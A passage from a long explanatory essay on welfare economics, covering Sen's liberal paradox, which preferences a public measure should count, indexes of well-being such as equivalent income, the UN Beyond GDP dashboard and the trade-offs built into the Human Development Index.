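This is a cycle. If Prude reads the book, society has overridden his right, and if nobody reads it, society has overridden Lewd's. If Lewd reads it, both men would have preferred that Prude read it. Sen proved that any method that obeys the Pareto principle and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each will produce such a cycle for some combination of individual orderings. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't assume independence or require a complete and transitive social ranking.

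The two men agree for opposite reasons, since Prude wants to protect Lewd and Lewd wants to shock Prude. Their agreement is a little like Mongin's spurious unanimity, except that the two men don't disagree about any facts. If each man cared only about what he himself read, the conflict would disappear.

The economists Hillinger and Lapham objected that liberals have never defended a general freedom to make choices that affect other people's welfare. In a reply also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) called this kind of liberalism an "empty box" because it would protect people's freedom only as long as nobody objected. He is clearly right if being upset by what someone else reads counts as an effect on welfare.

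### Limiting the Pareto principle

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. In 1976 he suggested that people can have a preference without wanting it to count. Lewd might admit that he would love to see Prude read the book, but think it is none of his business. The two men's agreement would then no longer give society a reason to override Prude's right.

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell see such conflicts as a reason to give up rights and fairness as independent principles, because anyone who holds them must sometimes favour rules that make everybody worse off. But whether Prude is worse off when Lewd reads the book depends on what well-being is. On a simple desire theory he is, because he would rather have read it himself. On a hedonist theory he is worse off only if the thought of Lewd's enjoyment would bother him more than several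 evenings with a book he hates.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) argues that fairness and the Pareto principle are compatible. A theory with several principles needs priority rules, which can put the Pareto principle first. Fairness then matters only when people's preferences conflict, so it never makes everyone worse off. Chang accepts that the resulting social rankings break some conditions that theorists often impose. His argument answers Kaplow and Shavell, but it protects Prude only if Prude is unwilling to give up his right.

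### Rights as permissions

Nozick thought Sen was wrong to describe a right as determining how society ranks two outcomes. In Nozick's view, a right lets a person settle some feature of the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed this idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* by describing rights as the actions open to each person.

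Their best-known example involves two people, here called Ana and Ben, who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Ana likes the two of them to match, while Ben likes them to differ. With Ana's shirt named first, their rankings are:

- Ana: white–white, blue–blue, white–blue, blue–white
- Ben: white–blue, blue–white, white–white, blue–blue

Neither Ana nor Ben knows what the other wants, so each chooses the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad. Ana risks her third choice if she wears white and her last if she wears blue. The same is true of Ben, so both wear white. But if Ana wears white, Ben would prefer the outcome in which he wears blue, and the two outcomes differ only in the colour of his own shirt. If his right to choose a shirt gives him the final say between them, as it could on Sen's account, then society has violated that right. This is hard to believe, since Ben chose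 his shirt himself.

Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, trace the problem to Sen's requirement that Ben's preference between two outcomes prevail regardless of which other outcomes are possible. If Ana's blue shirt were in the wash and Ben knew it, he would wear blue, and the two accounts would agree. They also point out that Sen's example has only one copy of the book, so somebody has to allocate it, and the two people are not making separate choices.

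Permissions don't capture everything about rights either. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for being Muslim. The action is the same in each case, so a list of permitted actions that ignores motives can't describe the worker's right. Sen also objected that the approach is too rigid to allow trade-offs between violations of rights, such as accepting a minor violation to prevent several serious ones. *Rights*, a review of the debate, replies that there are good reasons to refuse such trade-offs if rights matter because people would agree to them.

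Describing rights as permissions also doesn't remove the original conflict. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book and may do as they like with it. Lewd will read his and Prude will not, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd not. *The Liberal Paradox* (1996) examines several counterparts of Sen's theorem for rights of this kind. If Nozick replied that nobody's rights have been violated and that society should not correct the result, he too would be letting liberty override a unanimous preference, and his disagreement with Sen would mainly be about how to describe a right.

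### Trading rights away

Prude and Lewd could instead agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, an outcome both prefer. Gibbard argued in 1974 that people's rights are theirs to bargain away, so a liberal should allow this deal. However, Lewd will be tempted to read his copy in secret, and anyone enforcing the deal would have to check what he does at home. That could be a greater intrusion than the one his right was meant to prevent.

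People also don't always bargain as equals. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, adapt an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which a mine owner is the only employer in town and wants the workers to attend a particular church. Under one set of rules, an employment contract can require attendance, and a worker who has signed it needs the owner's consent to stop going. Under another, the worker keeps the right to decide whether to attend, whatever job he takes. In both cases the worker can refuse the job, the owner can refuse to hire him, and together they can bring about any combination of work and worship. The two sets of rules are therefore identical in a standard representation of rights, which lists only what each person or group can bring about.

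McQuillin and Sugden don't say which set is more liberal. Lewd can turn down Prude's offer and lose only some amusement, while an unemployed miner may have no way to feed his family except by accepting the offer he gets. This difference is a good reason to let people trade some rights and not others, but someone then has to decide which ones.

### Leaving some wishes out

If meddlesome wishes cause the trouble, society could ignore them from the start. Bernard Williams gave utilitarians a reason to consider this by imagining a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that they find even its presence very disagreeable. If expelling 100 people lowered the well-being of each by 1,000 units and raised that of each prejudiced person by one unit, 100,001 prejudiced people would be enough to justify it on utilitarian grounds. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are too far-fetched to test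 a moral theory. Chang answers that the prejudice needn't be unusually intense, because a larger majority or a smaller minority has the same effect. In less extreme cases, counting racist wishes might be just enough to decide the matter in favour of segregation.

In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and not external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting.

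Suppose 50 residents want a theatre and 40 want a boxing gym. Another 20 would use neither, but they dislike actors and side with the boxers. The theatre loses by 60 to 50, although more people wanted to use it than the gym. Dworkin objects that the theatregoers lost because of what others think of them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that each of the 20 was counted once, like everyone else, and that ignoring them would be undercounting. Hart is right about the arithmetic, and Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

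Dworkin's fuller argument is that some external preferences contradict the reason for counting preferences at all. Utilitarians give equal weight to everyone's preferences because they think people matter equally. A Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less, so a utilitarian who tries to satisfy him is helping to defeat utilitarianism. Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction, since a utilitarian can think a view is false and still count the wishes of people who hold it. But that utilitarian would become something like a political pollster, and might sacrifice people's own interests to a theory she rejects. Dworkin's argument would also exclude the political wishes of Rawls's followers, who do think people matter equally.

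Harsanyi wanted to exclude a narrower set of preferences, the antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarian morality is based on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences aren't counted. This seems a better argument than the one about double counting. It doesn't exclude Prude's wish, though, because Prude may sincerely want to save Lewd from corruption. Excluding well-meant wishes to interfere requires a further principle, such as Mill's view that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

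### A day of rest

Suppose most residents of the district belong to one church and want everything to close on Sundays. Some want quiet during the service, or a day when the whole family is free. A shopkeeper may want her rivals to close because she can't afford to be the only one who does. These wishes are about people's own lives, even though others must cooperate to satisfy them. Other churchgoers want their neighbours to stop working because they think Sunday work is a sin, even when it disturbs nobody. On Dworkin's view, the council should ignore that wish.

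Chang thinks Dworkin sometimes excludes too much. Dworkin would ignore an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because that wish depends on a view about what others should have. Chang objects that officials would then have to treat environmentalists' enthusiasm for recycling as a distortion to correct. Chang would count people's moral convictions so far as they concern their own lives. A churchgoer's refusal to work on Sundays would count in full. So would her wish not to hear a football match during prayers, but her wish to stop a match across town would not.

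Even this rule would do little for minorities. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's Sunday closing law, reasoning that, whatever its religious origins, it now provided a common day of rest. On the same day it upheld a similar Pennsylvania law challenged by Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers, who already closed on Saturdays and so lost a second day's trade. A common day off is most useful if it is the day most people want, so the majority can win even if only personal preferences count.

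Voting also doesn't reveal why people want the shops to close. Dworkin's solution was to give people rights in the areas where external preferences are most likely to decide the vote, such as speech, sex and personal relationships. A council that followed this approach might close large shops on Sundays but leave people free to work at home.

### A parent's concern for a child

External preferences can also come from love. A parent's wish for a child to be healthy is largely external by Dworkin's definition, because it is about what happens to someone else.

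Suppose two children are equally ill, the clinic can treat only one, and treatment would give either child 10 units of well-being. One is an orphan. The other has two parents and four grandparents, who would each gain 5 units from the child's recovery. If the relatives' gains count, treating the second child produces 10 + 6 × 5 = 40 units, compared with 10 for treating the orphan. Most people would find it unfair to turn the orphan away for having nobody to grieve for them. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for their families, but by 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.

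The relatives' grief would still be suffering, so a hedonist must accept that it is bad for them. But it need not give their child a stronger claim to treatment. It might give the clinic a reason to let parents stay overnight, since wanting to stay is a wish about their own lives as well as the child's.

Parents also make decisions for their children, and they can keep that authority even if their wishes are excluded from the total. They have it mainly because they usually know and love the child, and it is weaker when they don't act in the child's interests. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs. Sophists, Economists and Calculators* makes a related point about the biblical story of two women who claim the same baby. King Solomon proposes to cut the child in half. The real mother would rather give him up than let him die, but her rival would rather see him dead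 than with his mother. Solomon gives the child to the woman who wanted him to live. If the birth mother had been the malicious one, he should have ruled for the other woman.

To discount a wish, somebody has to look at what it is about, because the form of people's rankings is not enough to go on. In the story of Solomon, the real mother most wants to get the child herself, but would rather her rival get him than have him die. The rival also most wants to get him, but would rather he die than go to the real mother. A nature lover and a sports enthusiast might have the same pattern of preferences as the two women about whether to leave a reserve alone, build a swimming pool in it or build a tennis court, and neither would be wicked.

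### Who draws the line?

Asking residents only about their own lives would not separate personal preferences from external ones, because a churchgoer may sincerely say that living among people who keep the Sabbath is a large part of what makes her life good. Chang notes that Dworkin never specifies what counts as a "good", and that on a broad enough definition every external preference becomes a personal one. Dworkin may have meant only a person's own sensory or physical experiences. That definition would exclude the churchgoer's wish about a match she will never see or hear, but it would also exclude much of what desire theorists and objective-list theorists think makes a life go well.

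Judges and officials would face similar difficulties. The Institute for New Economic Thinking asks whether someone who buys a painting has the right to destroy it, and how the loss to art lovers differs from Prude's distress about Lewd's reading. One difference is that art lovers lose the chance to see the painting. If it would have stayed in a private house anyway, their complaint looks more like Prude's. Many people would still take it more seriously if the painting were a masterpiece, but they would then be relying on a view about the value of art.

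People could instead settle the matter in advance. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that come from a constitution that every member of the community has agreed to. Conflicts like Sen's can still arise, but they will be rare and the losses small if the constitution protects the right actions. People who don't know which side of future disputes they will be on have good reason to accept such a constitution, though a church that expects to remain the majority has less reason to.

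People may also describe the same act differently, as when one resident's gardening on a Sunday seems to another to profane the Lord's day. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even if a theory allows for these differences.

Excluding malicious wishes does not require a conception of the good. A hedonist can accept that cruelty is enjoyable, and even good for the sadist, and still hold that nobody else has a duty to provide that enjoyment. Protecting a private sphere from well-meant interference requires more, because someone has to decide which matters are a person's own business. A liberal can offer believers a fair exchange, in which they give up control over how their neighbours spend Sunday and the neighbours give up any power to keep them out of church. Many believers have accepted something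 like this without changing their minds about sin. But a man who expects God to punish the whole district for one Sunday football match does not think the match is only the players' business. In his view, the exchange would be fair only if his belief about God were false.

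## Can one measure of well-being serve people who value different things?

Even if the council ignores every wish about how other people should live, it still has to compare residents who want different things for themselves. If it wants to help whoever is worst off, it has to decide whether that is a rich resident in poor health or a poor resident in good health, and the two may disagree about how much health matters relative to wealth. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* sets two requirements for a public standard of well-being where people disagree in this way. As far as is reasonable, each person should recognise the standard as covering what she wants for herself and weighting those things as she would. The standard should also not treat any one view of well-being as superior to the others. It is hard to meet both requirements at once.

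### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls proposed comparing the means people have, not how well their lives are going. Primary goods are things that people need whatever they want from life. In his essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he lists five kinds:

- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience;
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation;
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility;
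- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect.

A believer and an atheist may want very different lives, but both need freedom of conscience and some money. Rawls also thought people need these goods to act fairly towards others and to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He wanted the same index of these goods for everyone, which officials could apply without asking how happy anyone was.

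Much of Rawls's list needs no weights. In his just society, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so only the last three goods can differ between people. His theory also makes the prospects of the worst-off group as good as possible, so it mainly needs weights for that group. He thought the better off would often have more of each remaining good anyway. For the worst off, he suggested asking which combination a representative member would rationally prefer, and admitted that this relied on intuitive estimates. In the 1982 essay he mostly used income and wealth alone, but conceded that this presumably could not settle the choice between a property-owning democracy and democratic socialism, which depends partly on how power and self-respect are weighed against income.

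Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, objected that as soon as there are two primary goods, somebody has to weigh one against the other. He thought this was in principle as hard as the comparisons of people's satisfaction that Rawls had hoped to avoid. To solve this, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested, much as Harsanyi had, that people might all have the same preferences if the things they ranked included personal traits as well as goods. Rawls rejected this because he thought citizens' conceptions of the good were opposed and even incommensurable.

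In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson turned Arrow's objection into a dilemma. If the index weights goods the same way for everyone, people with unusual priorities can complain that officials are judging their lives by someone else's conception of the good. If it uses each person's own weights, it seems to measure how far people get what they want, which means Rawls is comparing utility again.

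An index with common weights can also fall under a policy that everyone prefers. Suppose Ann thinks a unit of health is worth three units of income, and Ben thinks the reverse. Each has 5 units of both, so an index that adds them gives each person 10. A new policy would leave Ann with 2 units of income and 7 of health, and Ben with 7 of income and 2 of health. The index falls to 9 for both, but both prefer the new policy. By Ann's weights, her total rises from 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 to 2 + 3 × 7 = 23, and by Ben's weights, his rises by the same amount. Kaplow argues in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?* (2007) that this is a general problem for standards that measure several kinds of means. He thinks it should also trouble people who care more about freedom or consent than about well-being, presumably because everyone would agree to the change.

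Gibbard had already shown in 1979 that Rawls's theory could conflict with the Pareto principle even when income was the only good in the index. Rawls did not think this was serious, because the principle has only a subordinate role in his theory. He also held that the index was meant to settle the moral and practical problem of which claims citizens can make on one another, not to measure anything psychological. His answer is consistent, but the council would still need a good reason to refuse Ann and Ben a change they both want that uses fewer resources.

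### When more of everything is not better

Rawls hoped to need few weights, based on the idea that anyone with more of every good is better off, which economists call dominance. Sen relied on dominance too, since it seems to require no agreement about how much each good matters. But it conflicts with another attractive rule, that an index should respect each person's ranking of their own possible situations.

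Ann still ranks situations by income + 3 × health, and Ben by 3 × income + health. These totals show only the order of each person's preferences and can't be compared between people. Write each situation as (income, health). Then:

1. Ann is better off at (1, 8) than at (9, 2), because she prefers it, by 25 to 15.
2. Ann at (9, 2) is better off than Ben at (8, 1), because she has more of both.
3. Ben is better off at (8, 1) than at (2, 9), because he prefers it, by 25 to 15.
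4. Ben at (2, 9) is better off than Ann at (1, 8), because he has more of both.

Together these imply that Ann at (1, 8) is better off than herself.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, proves that if dominance holds for all combinations of goods, an index can respect people's preferences only if everyone ranks those combinations identically. If two people disagree about any pair of combinations, we can construct a cycle like this one from slightly larger and smaller versions of that pair. Surveys find broad agreement about which goods matter, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people who all prefer more income and more health to less can still rank combinations of the two differently.

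The second step looks less obvious. At (9, 2) Ann has plenty of money but hates her poor health. She would gladly exchange her situation for (1, 8), which Ben would find much worse than his own. Ben has slightly less of both goods, but in a mix much closer to the one he wants. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), Fleurbaey and Maniquet accept that the person with less of everything is sometimes better off.

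An objective-list theorist can keep dominance and give up respect for preferences. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, point out that only measures that ignore preferences can satisfy dominance in full, but they know of no ready-made theory of how to combine the goods on the list into one score. To keep dominance, the list theorist also can't let the weights vary between people. Pattanaik and Xu showed that dominance fails whenever one combination of goods is better than another for one person and worse for someone else, whatever the reason. For example, if schooling does more for a child than for a pensioner, and a warm house does more for the pensioner, an index that reflects this will conflict with dominance even if it ignores preferences.

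Redistribution leads to the same difficulty. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, consider the principle that society improves when someone with more of everything gives some of it to someone with less, as long as the giver still has more. As an example of how this can go wrong, suppose the council can move health between people as well as money, perhaps by reassigning nurses. The totals in the table use each person's own weights.

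| | Ann has | Ann's total | Ben has | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (9, 6) | 27 | (8, 1) | 25 |
| Ann gives Ben 2 of health | (9, 4) | 21 | (8, 3) | 27 |
| A change that both prefer | (1, 7) | 22 | (7, 8) | 29 |
| Ben gives Ann 2 of income | (3, 7) | 24 | (5, 8) | 23 |

Both people would rather be back at the start, even though each step seems to be an improvement. The two transfers go to the person with less of both goods, and both people want the change in between. But the first transfer took health from Ann, who values health highly, and the second took income from Ben, who values income highly. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that even minimal differences in preferences lead to this conflict. Brun and Tungodden reached a similar conclusion in 2004.

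### A way between common weights and satisfaction

The economist John Roemer replied to Arneson that an index could follow each person's preferences without measuring how satisfied anyone was, though he gave no example. Fleurbaey shows how to construct one, and his theorem about indexes explains why it is easy to miss. It involves three conditions:

- Respect: the index ranks each person's possible situations in the order that person does.
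- Ordinality: two people with the same goods and the same preference ordering are equally well off, however satisfied each of them feels.
- Independence: two people with the same goods and the same level of satisfaction are equally well off, whatever they think of other combinations of goods.

No index can meet all three conditions. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same goods, and a third person has those goods too, with Ann's preference ordering and Ben's level of satisfaction. By ordinality, the third person is exactly as well off as Ann. By independence, the third person is exactly as well off as Ben. So Ann and Ben must be equally well off whenever they have the same goods. But Ann is better off at (1, 8) than at (9, 2), and Ben is better off at (9, 2) than at (1, 8). Ann at (1, 8) is therefore better off than Ann at (9, 2), who is as well off as Ben at (9, 2), who is better off than Ben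 at (1, 8), who is as well off as Ann at (1, 8). This again implies that Ann at (1, 8) is better off than herself, which is a contradiction.

If an index doesn't have to satisfy respect, it can use the same weights for everyone. Fleurbaey calls such an index perfectionist, although a government could adopt one without holding any ideal of how people should live. The other option is to drop ordinality, which allows the index to measure satisfaction. Arneson's dilemma is that anyone who accepts independence has to choose between these two options.

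Giving up independence makes a third kind of index possible. Suppose Ann would rather have an equal share of society's resources than what she has now, while Ben prefers what he has to an equal share. If everyone has a claim to an equal share, Ann seems to have been treated worse, and we can tell this without comparing her feelings with Ben's. But the comparison violates independence because it depends on what they think of a combination of resources that neither of them has. Fleurbaey calls this the fairness approach. One example is the rule he and Mongin proposed for sharing bread and wine, in which each person's index is the fraction of the whole stock that would be as good for them as what they have.

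The fairness approach also keeps a little of dominance. For example, someone with half of every good in the stock is better off than someone with a third of every good, whatever either prefers. An index can respect everyone's preferences and still apply dominance along a single path of this kind, on which each combination contains more of everything than the one before. Fleurbaey proves that, under mild technical assumptions, any index that does both must meet ordinality and violate independence. So an index of satisfaction cannot both respect preferences and keep even this much of dominance.

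### Equivalent income

Adler and Decancq describe a version of this approach that gives everyone's score in money. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with a reference level of health, they would find just as good as their current situation. If someone is ill and earns £30,000, but would find £22,000 and perfect health just as good, their equivalent income is £22,000 when perfect health is the reference. They would be willing to pay the other £8,000 to be well.

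In the example, suppose y is income, h is health on a scale where 10 is perfect health, and r is the reference level of health. Equivalent income is then y + 3(h − r) for Ann and y + (h − r)/3 for Ben. If r is 5 and Ann has an income of 1 and health of 8, her equivalent income is 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.

| Situation | Reference health 1 | Reference health 5 | Reference health 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at (1, 8) | 22 | 10 | −5 |
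| Ann at (9, 2) | 12 | 0 | −15 |
| Ben at (8, 1) | 8 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Ben at (2, 9) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Every column respects both people's rankings of their own situations, and none contains a cycle. But the columns disagree about how Ann compares with Ben. At a reference level of 5, Ann at (9, 2) comes last, although she has more of both goods than Ben at (8, 1). At a reference level of 1, she comes second. Raising the reference by one point lowers Ann's scores by three and Ben's by only a third, because she cares more about health. At 1, both of Ann's situations rank above both of Ben's, and at 10 they both rank below. (A negative score means that Ann would rather be penniless and in perfect health than be in that situation.)

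If Ann is at (9, 2) and Ben is at (2, 9), Ann is worse off when the reference is 5 and Ben is worse off when it is 1. The choice of reference, a number few residents have heard of, could therefore determine whether a council that helps the worst off spends its money on a clinic for Ann or on cash for Ben.

Fleurbaey and the economist Erik Schokkaert have argued for perfect health as the reference. Suppose Ann and Ben are both perfectly healthy and each have an income of 5. With a reference of 10, both score 5, which seems right. With a reference of 1, Ann scores 32 and Ben scores 8, so the council would have reason to move money from Ann to Ben just because she values their good health more. This is a strong argument against a low reference. With perfect health as the reference, people's views about health affect the comparison only when somebody is ill.

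Those views then greatly affect the scores. If Ann and Ben both have an income of 5 and a health of 4, Ann scores −13 and Ben scores 3, so Ann has a stronger claim to help because she minds the same illness more. That may be fair if Ben simply cares about other things, but it is less fair if he has been ill for so long that he has given up on getting better, a problem known as adaptive preferences. Adler and Decancq say that officials can "launder" preferences first, correcting those that rest on misinformation or inconsistency and perhaps removing sadistic ones. But they add that what to launder is open to normative debate.

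Other goods have no obvious best level. One person may want company every evening, while another would rather live alone. Some economists would measure each person against their own ideal, so that someone who wants solitude doesn't count as deprived for having few visitors. The drawback is that two people with the same income and the same two visitors a week could get very different scores because one of them wanted many more visitors.

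Adler prefers a different measure, which develops Harsanyi's use of preferences between gambles. It can give different scores to two people who rank all certain outcomes the same way but accept different amounts of risk. To put everyone on a common scale, he suggests choosing one very good and one very bad combination of goods, and treating people who have the same one of these as equally well off, whatever their preferences. Someone still has to choose the two combinations, so this measure also faces the problem of choosing a reference.

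The choice between the two methods may matter less than it seems. Decancq and Neumann (2016) applied both to survey data on about 20,000 Germans and compared the results with measures based on income, life satisfaction and an objective index. The two methods were closer to each other than to any of these, both in how they ranked people and in the characteristics of those they placed in the bottom tenth. But Schokkaert and Decancq found some substantial differences between the methods when they studied whether Russia had made social progress between 1995 and 2005.

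### Who may choose the reference?

An economist can estimate Ann's equivalent income at any reference level, but choosing the level is a normative decision, as Adler and Decancq say repeatedly. The choice is important because Fleurbaey and Maniquet also find in their book that if a ranking of society's options respects people's preferences and is even slightly averse to inequality in resources, it has to give absolute priority to the worst off, as maximin does. Many people find that hard to accept, but Fleurbaey and Maniquet reply that their approach isn't only for radicals, because there are many ways to identify the worst off, including some that would suit a free-market libertarian. If so, whoever decides how to identify the worst off has most of the power over the ranking.

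The council could let residents vote on the reference, but each would have a reason to vote for the one that made them look worst off. Ann would want a reference of 10 and Ben would want 1. Rawls's theory suggests a remedy, because he imagines people agreeing on the index before they know their own place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be Ann or Ben could consider the argument for perfect health on its merits. They might still disagree, because they could differ about whether someone who minds an illness more should have a stronger claim to help.

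As a more modest safeguard, whoever chooses the reference level could publish the results for several levels. In the table, only comparisons between two situations of the same person stay the same in every column. But comparisons between people can also stay the same when the differences are larger. If Ann were at (1, 2) and Ben at (8, 9), Ben would be better off at every reference level from 1 to 10.

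### Sen's partial rankings

Sen doubted that a public standard had to rank everything. His "intersection approach" ranks one combination of goods above another only if it scores higher on every plausible set of weights. Suppose the only plausible weights are Ann's and Ben's. Then (9, 2) ranks above (5, 3), even though it contains less health, because it scores higher on both Ann's weights (15 to 14) and Ben's (29 to 18). But (9, 2) and (1, 8) remain unranked, because Ann and Ben disagree about which is better.

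Sen thought that this approach could take us "quite a distance". How far it goes depends on how similar people's weights are, and the survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues found that these weights differ widely. If some residents would give up almost any amount of income for health and others would give up almost none, the approach will rank few pairs of people except those in which one person has more of everything.

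Leaving some pairs unranked also doesn't remove the conflict between the index and respect for people's preferences, because the four-step cycle doesn't require the index to rank every pair. The second and fourth steps hold under Sen's approach, since Ann at (9, 2) has more of both goods than Ben at (8, 1), and Ben at (2, 9) has more of both than Ann at (1, 8). The approach avoids the cycle only by leaving open whether Ann is better off at (1, 8) or at (9, 2), although Ann has no doubt.

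Since Sen is interested in what people are able to do and be, he might prefer to compare people's options instead of the goods they end up with. But Fleurbaey proves that the same conflict arises if we count two people with the same menu of options as equally well off. A menu with excellent doctors and badly paid jobs suits Ann much better than Ben. Fleurbaey grants that a poorly designed menu may do less harm than a poor combination of goods, because it leaves some choice, but he sees no reason to ignore people's preferences about what is on it.

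The council could adapt Sen's idea by looking for agreement across reference levels instead of weights. It would judge one person better off than another only if the first has a higher equivalent income at every reference level the council considers reasonable. This always respects people's rankings of their own situations and can't produce a cycle. If every level from 1 to 10 is reasonable, the council can be confident that Ann at (1, 2) needs help more than Ben at (8, 9). It can't say whether Ann at (9, 2) needs help more than Ben at (2, 9) unless it rules out some levels. The argument for perfect health is a reason to rule out the low ones.

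## Who chooses the indicators and weights in official measures of progress?

A council comparing Ann with Ben must decide which goods to count, how to weight them and perhaps which reference level to use. Statistical offices and international bodies make similar decisions about whole countries. In 2024, United Nations member states asked for measures of progress to use alongside gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The experts who took on this work publicly explained most of their choices and admitted they could not make one of them.

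### Fourteen experts and 31 indicators

In May 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 14 experts to advise on measures of progress beyond GDP. They served in a personal capacity, according to *UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group to Advise on Beyond GDP*, published by the research institute IISD. The economists Nora Lustig and Kaushik Basu chaired the group, whose members included the World Bank's chief statistician and Joseph Stiglitz, who had led a similar commission in France. Most members were economists or statisticians, and none represented a government, so their authority to speak about other people's lives rested on their expertise and the people they consulted.

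A UN expert group consulted governments, academics, campaigners and UN bodies, and opened an online survey to anyone. The survey asked people to comment on the group's draft and say how they defined progress. According to the United Nations' *Consultations by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP*, it reached more than 6,000 people and organisations, and hundreds responded. Many wanted more attention to the environment, and many worried about the cost of collecting data. People who answer a UN survey about GDP are not representative of the world's population, so their answers can show what the experts had overlooked but not what most people want.

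In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 separate indicators with no overall score. Fourteen describe people's lives now, including healthy life expectancy, time spent on unpaid care and loneliness. Six cover inequality and poverty, six cover what a country will leave to later generations, and five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet. The group preferred indicators that were relevant to policy, easy to understand, based on international standards and already available for most of the world. It took almost half of the indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015.

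These are sensible criteria for a statistician, but they favour what governments already measure. When the Pew Research Center asked people what made their lives meaningful, family was the most common answer in most countries. On the dashboard, family life appears only indirectly, through loneliness, unpaid care and violence by partners, and religion doesn't appear.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Interim Progress Report* (2025) mentioned people's ability to take part in society's decisions as a possible indicator of governance, but the final dashboard also has no indicator of free elections or a free press. It measures the present quality of institutions by the share of people who were satisfied with their last experience of public services, which can be high even in a country where people can't vote.

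The group reports that many of the people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators. Leaving these out may be necessary for every government to accept the list, but the list then partly reflects what governments are willing to be judged on. The group seems aware of this, since it asks academics and civil society to do their own analyses of subjects such as human rights, where governments may have a conflict of interest.

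### What a year of life is worth in the Human Development Index

If a country's homicide rate falls while loneliness rises, a dashboard that lists the two separately doesn't show whether life there has improved overall. An index combines them into one score, but somebody must first decide how large a fall in homicide makes up for a given rise in loneliness. People who read the score seldom see that trade-off.

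The best-known example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. For each of them UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum, and scores a country by how far it has got from one to the other. In UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025), life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years and annual income from $100 to $75,000. If L is life expectancy and y is income, the health score H and the income score Y are:

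H = (L − 20) / (85 − 20)

Y = (ln y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes an extra dollar count for less as income rises. If E is the score for schooling, the index is:

HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3)

The formula contains no price for a year of life, but anyone can derive one from it:

1. A small gain in life expectancy, ΔL, raises H by the proportion ΔL / (L − 20).
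2. A small gain in income, Δy, raises ln y by about Δy / y. It therefore raises Y by the proportion Δy / (y(ln y − ln 100)).
3. Since the formula multiplies H by Y, a small rise in one cancels a fall in the other when the two proportions are equal.
4. At the margin, one year of life expectancy is therefore worth y(ln y − ln 100) / (L − 20) of annual income.

In a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, that comes to 1,000 × 2.303 ÷ 40, or about $58. With an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is 50,000 × 6.215 ÷ 60, or about $5,200. A policy that added a year to life expectancy but cost each person $60 a year would therefore lower the poor country's HDI, while the rich country's HDI would rise even if the same gain cost $4,000 per person a year.

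The two maximums cancel out of the result, but the minimums affect it considerably. If UNDP had set the minimum life expectancy at 30 years instead of 20, the year of life in the poor country would be worth $77.

The $58 is the value of a single year of life. Over a life of 60 years it adds up to about $3,450, or nearly three and a half years' income. The same calculation for the rich country gives more than eight years' income, so a year of life in the poor country is valued less even relative to what people there earn.

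Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, objected to this after UNDP changed the formula in 2010. Until then UNDP had averaged the three scores, which made a year of life worth about 10% of income everywhere. It began multiplying them so that a high score on one could not so easily make up for a very low score on another. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) pointed out that the change had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise it. In the two examples above, a year of life is now worth 5.8% of income in the poor country and 10.4% in the rich one.

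Zimbabwe was the most extreme case. Its income was only slightly above the 2010 formula's minimum of $163, so a tiny rise increased its income score by a large proportion. Ravallion calculated that an extra 52 cents of income per person would have raised Zimbabwe's HDI more than an extra year of life expectancy. In an earlier version of *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, he warned that a poor country's HDI could rise even if its health system collapsed, as long as its economy grew a little.

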